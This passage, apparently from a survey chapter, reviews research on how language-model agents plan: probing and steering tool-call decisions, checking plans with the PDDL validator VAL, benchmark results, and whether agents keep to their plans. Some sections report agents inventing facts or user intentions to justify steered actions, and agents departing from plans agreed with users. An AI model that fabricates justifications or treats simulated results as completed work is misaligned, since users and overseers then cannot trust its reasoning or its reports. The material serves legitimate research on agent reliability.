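The interventions did not show that the decoded plan drives the moves. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different position. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching all layers together changed it, but only when the patch was applied to the tokens describing the grid or to the token just before the move.

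Tests of larger models were less formal. When most of the grid was hidden until the agent came near, GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. Its written reasoning was mostly about its current position and left out past moves. Nobody probed its activations. Later models may do better.

### Deciding to call a tool

For an agent with tools, the shortest plan is the decision to make the next call. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that, before two reasoning models had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether they would call a tool. The probe's AUROC was over 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random case with a call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from the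 request itself. If none of the available tools fits the request, a probe could detect the mismatch without detecting a decision.

Steering gives stronger evidence. At the highest strength, pushing the activations towards or away from a tool call reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way they were pushed. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. For this model and benchmark, two AI judges gave the same classification to 58 reversals towards a call. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied mainly on invented facts, settings or user intentions.

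In these cases, the written reasoning justified an action that the researchers had induced by steering the model. But they kept steering while the model reasoned, so the experiment does not show that the model had selected the action before it began reasoning.

Other studies find that some decisions form during reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. Before reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 that a classifier achieved from the text alone. After reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. When the same model answered without reasoning, the decision was readable immediately, at 0.997. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that, within one model family, signs of a needless tool call appeared mostly by the end of reasoning, while signs of a missing call were often readable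 before reasoning began.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe could detect from a model's activations whether a tool was needed, even when the agent did not act accordingly. The choice between tools is easier to influence. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering switched the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of test pairs across eight models.

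Each of these decisions concerns a single call, while moving a firm's 300 files takes hundreds of calls. Models clearly do some planning without writing it down, but none of these experiments found an unwritten plan of that length. Most of the models probed were small, and outside researchers cannot read the activations of the strongest closed models. For a long task, agents like those studied probably depend on a written plan they can look back at, much as most of Ma and Rui's models looked back at the rhyme word. Even then, the plan may not determine the next call, since the written reasoning in the volume example did not cause the action.

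## Tests with plan checkers: producing valid plans and verifying them

A program can check a model's written plan if someone has described the task in a form the program can read. Planning researchers use PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) for this. A PDDL domain file lists the types of object and the actions, with each action's preconditions and effects, much like the table for the file-moving plan. A task file adds the particular objects, the start state and the goal.

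### How VAL steps through a plan

The standard validator for PDDL is VAL, a program from 2004. It reads the domain and problem files and a plan, then simulates the plan one action at a time. If the plan fails because an action's preconditions are not met, VAL identifies the first such action (*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, 2026).

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, print VAL's output for a small example. Two servers are switched on and run a search service. Each has room for three batches of traffic and currently handles one: b1 on server 1 and b2 on server 2. A third batch, b3, has no server yet. The goal is to have all three batches on server 1 and to have server 2 switched off. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed four steps:

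| Step | Preconditions | Load on server 1 afterwards | Load on server 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take b2 off server 2 | b2 is on server 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Put b2 on server 1 | b2 has no server; server 1 is on, runs the service and has room | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Put b3 on server 1 | b3 has no server; server 1 is on, runs the service and has room | 3 | 0 |
| 4. Switch off server 2 | server 2 is on and has no load | 3 | 0 |

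Every precondition is true by the time its action runs, and the goal is true after step 4, so VAL accepts the plan. When the plan instead began by switching off server 2, VAL rejected it and reported that the server's load was 1 when it should have been 0.

VAL is a sound checker, which means it never accepts a plan that is invalid according to the two files. It uses no other information about the servers.

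### A model proposes and a validator decides

A sound checker makes an unreliable planner usable. The model proposes a plan and VAL checks it. If the plan fails, the harness sends the first error back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues named this type of design LLM-Modulo in 2024. A model that plans poorly may need more attempts or never produce a valid plan, but every plan that passes is valid according to the files.

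If each attempt is independently valid with probability p, the chance of at least one valid plan in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, this is about 89%. Real attempts are less independent, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

The checker's errors matter more than the number of attempts. If it accepts a valid plan with probability r and an invalid one with probability f, the share of accepted plans that are valid is

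pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

A sound checker never accepts an invalid plan (f = 0), so 100% of the plans it accepts are valid. If a second language model does the checking and is right 90% of the time about both valid and invalid plans, then only 69% of the accepted plans are valid when 20% of the generated plans are (p = 0.2). More attempts do not raise that figure, because the loop stops at the first plan the checker accepts.

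Researchers also use VAL outside such loops. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) lists filtering finished plans, repairing them and cleaning datasets as uses. The paper also uses VAL's verdicts as a reward in training.

### PlanBench and the early results on self-critique

PlanBench, a test suite from 2023, made this kind of checking the usual way to measure planning by language models. It turns PDDL tasks into ordinary language. In Blocksworld, for example, the model rearranges stacks of blocks with an arm that holds one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames the objects and relations. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that this removes the verbal cues and tests whether the model has recovered the underlying structure.

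Early models wrote plausible plans that failed validation. When researchers changed the names in the problems, success fell to almost zero, which suggested that the models were retrieving familiar solutions. In work first published in 2024, Kaya Stechly and colleagues found that having a model critique its own plans made them worse, while using a sound external verifier made them better. The improvement came mainly from sampling plans until the verifier accepted one, rather than from the content of the criticism.

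### How recent models score

Results have changed with reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks from eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. The tasks were much harder than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks. The largest Blocksworld task here had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and the conventional planning programs they were compared with had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. In a second version of the tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string.

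| Model or program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved more tasks than the best conventional planner, and only 14 fewer when the names were meaningless. Memory may account for some of this, since the model's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But it never recognised the other four, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across them, so recall of known puzzles can't explain most of its success.

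Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. When a conventional planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model can return an invalid one, so a user of Gemini 3.1 Pro would still need VAL to identify the valid plans.

Scores for 2026 models vary widely between tests. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks from four PlanBench sets, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%, depending on the set. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, graded each plan by comparing it with a reference solution instead of using a validator, which can lead to rejecting a valid plan that takes a different route. GPT-5-mini also averaged 76.6% as a planner on the same sets, so GPT-5.4's low scores may be due to how the researchers ran or graded it.

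Reasoning before answering greatly improved scores on *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning under constraints in Bangla that includes impossible tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the exact reference answer 98.7% of the time, and two other configurations that reasoned first scored 80.3% and 85.1%. No configuration that answered directly scored above 30.9%, and seven of them did worse than a program that always answers "infeasible" would. Performance is still uneven across types of problem. On the spatial puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), which involve knots and enclosures, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% at planning. On the easiest level it scored 81.9%, against 99.9% for people.

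### Planning first or acting step by step

All of these tests require a complete plan, but an agent usually chooses each action after seeing some results. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks, using VAL to check both.

The researchers wrote 50 tasks, with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks in each of five domains: Blocksworld, a robot with two grippers, parcel logistics, server loads and hospital beds. The models read a description in plain English but could not see the PDDL files, which determined whether each action was possible. In the offline condition, the model returned a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. In the online condition, it worked as an agent, making calls to inspect the current state or the list of actions and calls to change the state. An impossible action ended the episode at once, on the reasoning that it could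 be unsafe in a real system.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In the offline tests, each model tried every task with six prompting strategies, for 1,200 episodes. In the online tests, each model tried every task with three agent designs, for another 600 episodes.

GPT-4o had the best result in both conditions. It solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks (31 of 40) offline, with a prompt to think step by step, and 40% (16 of 40) online, as a ReAct agent. All four models did worse online. Impossible actions caused most of the failures in both conditions, appearing in 89% of the failed offline plans and ending 84% of the failed online episodes.

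These models are old by 2026 standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Google has since released Gemini 3 and 4. The researchers chose four models without built-in reasoning because the prompting strategies were designed for such models. The success rates are therefore poor estimates for current agents. The comparison between offline and online work is more informative because each model was tested in both conditions.

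#### Why acting online need not be worse

It may seem natural that acting step by step is harder than writing a plan. The researchers prove that in their benchmark it never has to be. Take any offline planner P. An online agent can copy it as follows:

1. It makes c inspection calls, enough to reconstruct the task description.
2. It runs P internally and obtains a plan π, without touching the environment.
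3. It carries out the steps of π in order.
4. It submits the result.

This takes c + |π| + 1 calls, where |π| is the number of steps. Every action has a fixed effect and nothing else changes the state, so the agent passes through exactly the states that VAL would simulate. If P's plan is valid, the agent succeeds. If P correctly declares the task unsolvable, the agent can submit that answer.

The limit on calls, the only remaining possible obstacle, was high enough for every shortest plan and for every successful offline plan in the study. Four inspection calls are enough here, so a shortest plan of L steps needs L + 5 calls. The limit for solvable tasks was 20 calls or 3L, whichever was larger, and L + 5 never exceeds it.

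The gap between 77.5% and 40% therefore comes from the agents, not the environment. The proof does not show what in the agents causes the gap, and it assumes that actions always work. In the file-moving example, creating the folder can fail silently, so looking between steps has a value that this benchmark could not measure.

#### Agents rarely looked before they acted

The instructions advised the agents to query the state when unsure, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes that included any action, the agent never queried the state.

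This is a poor habit, but it can't fully explain the gap, because the offline planners did not look either. The researchers suggest that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they seldom checked. They compare these agents to the bold agents in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, which finished a plan before reconsidering it.

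Adding a critic did not help. The critic was a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. Impossible actions ended 66% of episodes on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it, while the share of these episodes that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic received only the same history as the agent and could not query the state. The researchers recommend that a sound validator block impossible actions before they reach the environment, but they leave open whether agents would recover after being blocked.

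#### Tasks with no solution

For ten of the 50 tasks, no valid plan existed. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. In another, the goal was a circular tower of blocks. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and 13 of those were on a single task, in which neither gripper could pick up a ball. They declared a solvable task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 episodes.

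Newer models can do much better when the question is posed as a puzzle, as GPT-6.1 Sol's score on *BANGLAPLAN* shows, but agents with tools may still find it difficult. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that the agents it tested still had great difficulty recognising infeasible tasks and stopping, and that no model was best at both completing feasible tasks and detecting infeasible ones. Agents that stopped early used far fewer tokens than those that kept trying until they failed.

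### Stepping through a simulator

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a chance to recover from mistakes, which agents in the hidden-model study did not have. The agent could try an action in a simulator, see the new state, ask which actions were possible, and start again from the beginning, so an impossible action only wasted time.

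Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was tested on 102 Blocksworld tasks with a limit of three minutes each. For comparison, the same model wrote whole plans and, if a plan was invalid, started again without being told what was wrong.

| Method | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, retried until one is valid | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| One action at a time in the simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
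| Conventional planner | 87 (85.3%) | none |

The agent solved three more tasks at 5.7 times the cost per solution. With one run per task, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Still, stepping through the task did not lower the success rate here, whereas it roughly halved the rate for most models in the hidden-model study. Part of that drop may therefore come from the rule that one impossible action ends the episode, although the models and tasks also differed.

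Göbel and colleagues argue that the simulator's feedback was too weak to help much. It confirmed that an action was possible, but not whether the agent was getting closer to the goal. A failing test gives a programming agent more direction because it points to a particular fault. Göbel and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by adding a measure of distance to the goal. It does fit the fact that the agent gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable, although the same model found valid plans for four of them when it wrote whole plans.

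### Checking plans without a formal model

VAL can't check a plan until someone has written the PDDL files, and few real tasks come with them. A language model can translate a request into PDDL, and La Malfa and colleagues use VAL's logs to repair such translations before a conventional planner produces the plan. With this system, GPT-5.4's scores on the four PlanBench sets rose to between 90% and 100%. But a well-formed translation can still describe the wrong task, and VAL will then accept a plan for that task. According to the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL on one benchmark had the right meaning.

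The alternative is to have a language model judge the plan directly. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 recordings of people controlling a simulated robot to do household tasks such as making a sandwich. The recordings included unnecessary and contradictory actions and left out necessary ones, and the researchers labelled these errors by hand. One model judged each sequence of actions and listed which to remove or add, and another revised the sequence. They repeated this until the first model listed no more changes or five rounds had passed.

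The researchers report that OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest recall (the share of real errors that the judge flagged) at 90%, with 80% precision (the share of flagged actions that really were errors). DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but found at most 68% of the errors. The best combination was Gemini 2.5 as both judge and reviser, with 89% recall and 99% precision. A simple rule-based program found 22% of the errors.

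The judges tended to miss objects that someone picked up long before they were needed. They also raised false alarms, for example by flagging a second plate picked up while setting a table as a repeat of the first. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. The process ended within three rounds in 96.5% of cases, but this shows only that the judge flagged nothing further.

#### Why the judge did better than self-critique

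The experiments tested different tasks, which makes it hard to compare these scores with the much lower early results on self-critique. The household judge had to find individual errors. Judging a whole plan is a stricter test, because a single missed error leaves the plan invalid. If a judge has an 89% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, it will find all the errors in a plan with three of them about 70% of the time.

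The errors were also easier to recognise from general knowledge. A judge can see that a remote control does not belong in a cooking task without tracking the state, but to see that the eleventh move in a Blocksworld plan is impossible, it has to work out where every block is after the first ten. The household judge also started from sequences that people had recorded, not from its own plan, and the judges were newer than the models in the early self-critique studies. The researchers' labels set the standard for the household sequences, while a formal model set it for the Blocksworld plans. The results therefore do not conflict, and the household study does not show that a language model can replace VAL.

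### Plans that run but still go wrong

An experiment with 2026 models tests self-critique more directly, because a program checks the result. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks, averaging about 27 actions each. A simulated kitchen ran the plans and recorded any impossible action, such as picking up an egg with full hands. It then searched the final state for hidden failures, which block no action but spoil the result, such as an oven left on or a salad prepared on a board that had held raw chicken.

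At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors, and between 29% and 56% contained a hidden failure. Many of these hidden failures were irreversible, such as contaminating a salad with bacteria that no later step can remove.

Lu and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the plans. In self-critique, the model reviewed its finished plan against a checklist that included food safety and missing steps. In a method they call counterfactual foresight, the model predicted the effects of each action before adding it to the plan. A ReAct agent instead received feedback from the simulated kitchen after every action. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

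| Method | Impossible actions per plan | Hidden failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written in one go | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Review against a checklist | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Predicting each action's effects | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Feedback after each action (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Self-critique clearly helped GPT-5.4 and helped Claude Opus 4.6 even more, cutting the share of Opus's plans with any failure from 89% to 56%. It did little for the three open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Flash made more errors per plan after the review. The early finding that self-critique makes plans worse therefore no longer holds for every model. Part of the benefit may come from telling the model what to look for. When the researchers only showed GPT-5.4 examples of hidden failures beforehand, 32% of its plans were free of errors, almost as many as with the review.

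Feedback after each action eliminated nearly all the impossible actions but increased the number of hidden failures. The kitchen returned an error when the agent's hands were full, but not when the chopping board was dirty. Each correction also added more actions, which created more opportunities for contamination. Many failures in real tools also produce no error message.

VAL would accept many of these plans if the goal were only a salad on the table. For VAL to reject them, the files would have to describe how contamination spreads, and the goal would have to include a clean salad and a cold oven. The simulated kitchen detected these failures because its designers had written such rules into it, and it will also miss any hazard they left out.

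### Checks attached to each subtask

A planner can also decide in advance how to check each part of the work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built VeriMAP, in which GPT-4.1 divides a task into subtasks and writes checks for each one. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a language model. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out the subtask, and the checks run on its output. If any check fails, GPT-4o-mini tries again, up to three times by default. If the output still fails, GPT-4.1 writes a new plan.

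In one example, the model had to find a number that never solves an equation, whatever the value of another quantity in it. It answered −2 and 2, and a general reviewer accepted both. VeriMAP's Python check substituted each number into the equation and showed that −2 always solves it, so the model tried again and correctly answered 2.

VeriMAP was more accurate than a similar system with a general reviewer on all five benchmarks, and its advantage was largest on hard programming and mathematics problems. Even so, many wrong answers passed its checks:

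| Benchmark | Wrong final answers | Wrong answers that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 59.5% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 58.8% | 55.4% |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 21.8% | 21.2% |

Both columns give percentages of all tasks. The checks caught more than half of the wrong programs but almost none of the wrong answers in mathematics and question answering. One likely reason is that a check can run a program on an example, while checking an answer in mathematics often means solving the problem again. The stricter checks on programs also rejected correct programs in 21.6% of BigCodeBench-Hard tasks.

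The same model writes the plan and the checks, so a misunderstanding can affect both. In the file-moving example, a planner that relies on success messages might write a check that only counts those messages.

### What a check before execution verifies

VeriMAP checks finished output, but VAL, the household judge and the simulated kitchen check a sequence of actions without acting in the real environment, so they can only verify a proposal. For example, VAL's result for the file-moving plan is the same whether the move later succeeds, fails or never begins.

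When VAL reached the end of the four-step server plan, it printed "Plan executed successfully" before checking whether the plan met the goal. VAL had only simulated the steps. If a harness copies that message into an agent's context, the agent may later treat it as a record of finished work, even though no command has reached a server.

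## Experiments on whether a written plan governs action

A valid plan helps only if the agent acts on it, and a ReAct loop does not make it do so. Two large experiments from 2026 compared plans with the actions that followed them. The agents wrote their own plans in one experiment, while the researchers supplied a plan and varied it in the other.

### How often agents keep to their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran agents under three conditions:

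- With no plan, a ReAct agent received only the task.
- With a plan in context, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, and a ReAct agent received it as text. Nothing enforced it.
- With a dedicated executor, the model chose a type of plan, and a simple rule (the router) passed the task to a program built to run plans of that type.

The agents used three open-weight models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. They were asked to do household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), complete tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and resolve bug reports from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified).

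To score the agents that had a plan in context, a program discarded any plan steps that did not call for an action and matched the rest to the agent's actions. It counted the plan as kept only if each of these steps had a match, in the planned order, but it allowed extra actions between them. For example, one plan began with going to the countertop and taking a mug. The agent had to visit two countertops to find the mug, which still counted as keeping the plan. The program did not check whether the actions worked.

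Agents kept to their plans in the following shares of runs:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's text gives narrower ranges (22% to 45% outside WebArena and 65.6% to 69.1% on it), but its detailed results do not support them. The text also attributes the higher rates on WebArena to shorter plans, but in the detailed results those plans averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as many as elsewhere, so the reason for the higher rates is unclear.

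Agents followed long plans less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this drop is expected, because missing one step counts as failing the whole plan. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would follow 33% to 41% of four- and five-step plans and 21% to 26% of six- and seven-step plans. DeepSeek's rates were 36.7% and 21.4%. Gemma's rate fell much faster, from 49.6% to 4.8%. Many of its longer plans consisted of nested subgoals, and it followed only 0.8% of those.

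These percentages are rough because people often disagree about whether a run followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. The program was therefore about as reliable as a person.

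The method of measurement can also create an apparent gap between what a model says it will do and what it does. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared each model's stated move with its actual move. A program that looked for the stated move in free text found a mismatch in 22% to 26% of cases, often because the model had mentioned several options. When the models wrote their decision after a fixed label, the mismatch was 0.7% to 1.8%. Models therefore nearly always do what they have just said they would. Departures from a plan probably depend more on the number of steps and the new information that arrives between them.

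### What dedicated executors add

Oota and colleagues built four executors and tried each of them on every task, whatever type of plan the model would have chosen. These were the success rates on ALFWorld:

| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan in context | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Executor: fixed plan, run in order | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
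| Executor: one step at a time, with replanning | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Executor: subgoals given to separate workers | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Executor: several rival plans, best run chosen | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

The paper's main result is DeepSeek's rise from 48% to 92%. The 92% comes from the search executor, which writes up to four alternative plans and runs each one from a fresh start. An automatic judge then picks the best run, without access to whether any run succeeded. The executor averages more than three attempts per task, so it has more chances to succeed than an agent that tries once.

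To separate the two effects, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times per task and had the same judge choose among the runs. With DeepSeek, the chosen run succeeded on 52.6% of tasks, and at least one of the three runs succeeded on 60.0%. Extra attempts can therefore explain roughly 16 of the 48 points by which the search executor beat the agent without a plan. The subgoal executor also reached 84.0% without rival plans. With Qwen, extra attempts explain more, since at least one of the three unplanned runs succeeded on 75.8% of tasks, close to the search executor's 79.6%.

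Enforcing the order of a plan did not produce most of DeepSeek's gain. The executor that ran a fixed plan in order, without replanning, beat putting the plan in context by only 8 points for DeepSeek and 1 point for Qwen, though it helped Gemma a great deal. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek's score from 47.2% to 37.2%. The larger gains came from executors that revised plans, divided up the work or compared alternatives. The search executor needs an environment it can reset, so an agent moving a firm's files could use it only on a copy.

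The models were poor at choosing an executor. DeepSeek solved 72.1% of ALFWorld tasks when it chose the executor, far fewer than it would have solved by always using search. When Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, success did not reliably change, so the choices seem to reflect a model's general preferences more than the needs of the task. Showing the models example tasks labelled with the best executor often helped, most of all on ALFWorld.

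### A good plan is weak evidence of success

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores a plan's quality separately from how closely the agent follows it, because an agent can strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem. Oota and colleagues used a similar scale from 0 to 3. A language model rated each plan after seeing the plan, the goal and the available tools, but not the run.

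On ALFWorld, the correlation between a plan's rating and task success was never stronger than 0.181, so ratings accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek's plans in context averaged 2.84 out of 3 and led to success 48% of the time, while its plans for the search executor averaged 2.53 and led to success 91% of the time. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. Still, a sensible plan is weak evidence that the task succeeded.

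### Changing the plan that an agent receives

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans given in the agent's instructions. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent that receives a standard plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that shows the bug (reproduction), change the code (patching) and test the change (validation). The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all old by late 2026. Most of the analysis covers 497 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified.

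Each model worked under eight settings:

- the standard plan;
- no plan;
- the standard plan without reproduction;
- the standard plan without validation;
- the standard plan with the project's existing tests run at the start and end;
- the standard plan with a written summary of changes at the end;
- the standard plan with patching before reproduction;
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps.

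Liu and colleagues measured compliance as

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity falls below 1 when the agent does kinds of work that are not in the plan.

Suppose an agent starts reproduction at action 1, navigation at action 5, patching at action 8 and validation at action 10. It covers all four phases, but at most three are in the planned order, so its order score is 3/4. If it does nothing outside the plan, its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order, but its compliance is still 0.63, so an agent can get a middling score without ever testing its change.

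These broad phases are much easier to recognise than the individual steps in the ALFWorld plans. Two people labelled 320 actions, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the automatic ones (κ = 0.99).

Compliance with the plan varied between models. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added other work. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, probably because it failed more often on hard bugs and also followed the plan more closely on them.

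#### Why a poor plan can be worse than none

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan than with the standard one. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which still went through many of the plan's phases. The drop was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely when given it.

Models often did worse with a plan that lacked a phase than with no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase. The incomplete plan seems to have led them to skip a useful step they would otherwise have taken. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it relied on that phase to find and correct bad patches.

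The pattern varied between models. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, lost little when the plan left it out. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with incomplete plans, but largely because it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended. This happened on 349 bugs when the plan omitted reproduction and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end. R1's results are therefore better evidence that the model was sensitive to changes in its instructions than that the plans were poor.

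The standard plan sometimes hindered the agent. After Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation between runs, each model still had between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed only without the plan. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The models may have seen some of these fixes in training, so this is not clear evidence that skipping the test is a good strategy.

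### Reminding an agent of its plan

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Compliance, as Liu and colleagues measured it, rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three, so closer compliance does not explain why those three improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders bring the agent back to the repair after it has drifted into unrelated parts of the code.

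*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that shows the model its current plan in every round. The plan affected when both weaker and stronger models stopped. Weaker models solved more tasks because they kept working long enough to attempt a change. Stronger models made fewer redundant checks after a change, which mainly lowered the cost and had little effect on success.

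The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) receives reminders only when the harness detects a problem, such as when the agent tries to finish with items still open on its task list or does not act on an approved plan. The reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that replacing a model's current reasoning with reasoning from a different decision could change its preferred action, though less so once the preference was firm. This helps explain why a plan written many steps earlier may lose influence, since the model's newer reasoning also affects what it does.

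*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compared a model's activations with and without the exchange in which it wrote its plan, while keeping all its actions and observations the same. For Llama-3.1-70B on ALFWorld, the difference was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 just before the second (0 would mean that the activations pointed in the same direction). By the second action, the first action and the reasoning behind it already reflected the plan, so the original text had less to add. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had forgotten the plan. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

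Keeping the plan in context is not enough if the agent loses its earlier messages. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta's agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when the harness kept only the instructions and the last four messages. Adding the plan back gave 20.7%, and adding reminders gave 24.7%. The researchers did not keep the data needed to calculate error margins, but neither method came close to the success rate with full history. An agent whose plan says to copy the files next also needs a record of which ones it has already copied.

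### Should agents follow their plans?

These results may suggest that designers should make agents follow their plans, since agents often depart from them without being told to, and dedicated executors can greatly improve agents' success. Users also object to departures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported problems, counted 763 cases of agents departing from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user, and only 35 of agents failing to adapt to changed circumstances. But users may notice a broken agreement more easily than excessive rigidity, so these counts do not show which causes more failures.

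On the opposite reading, agents are often right to leave a plan. One ALFWorld agent planned to put a pillow on the sofa and then search for a second one, but it found both pillows in the same armchair and had no reason to search again. Devstral-small kept writing its reproduction test before the patch even when the plan put the patch first, which Liu and colleagues consider sensible. They conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

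Whether a plan should bind the agent depends on the step. Looking for the second pillow is unnecessary if the agent already knows where it is, so the agent should be free to skip that step. But a harness should enforce the comparison that comes before deleting a firm's original files, because skipping it would put the files at risk.

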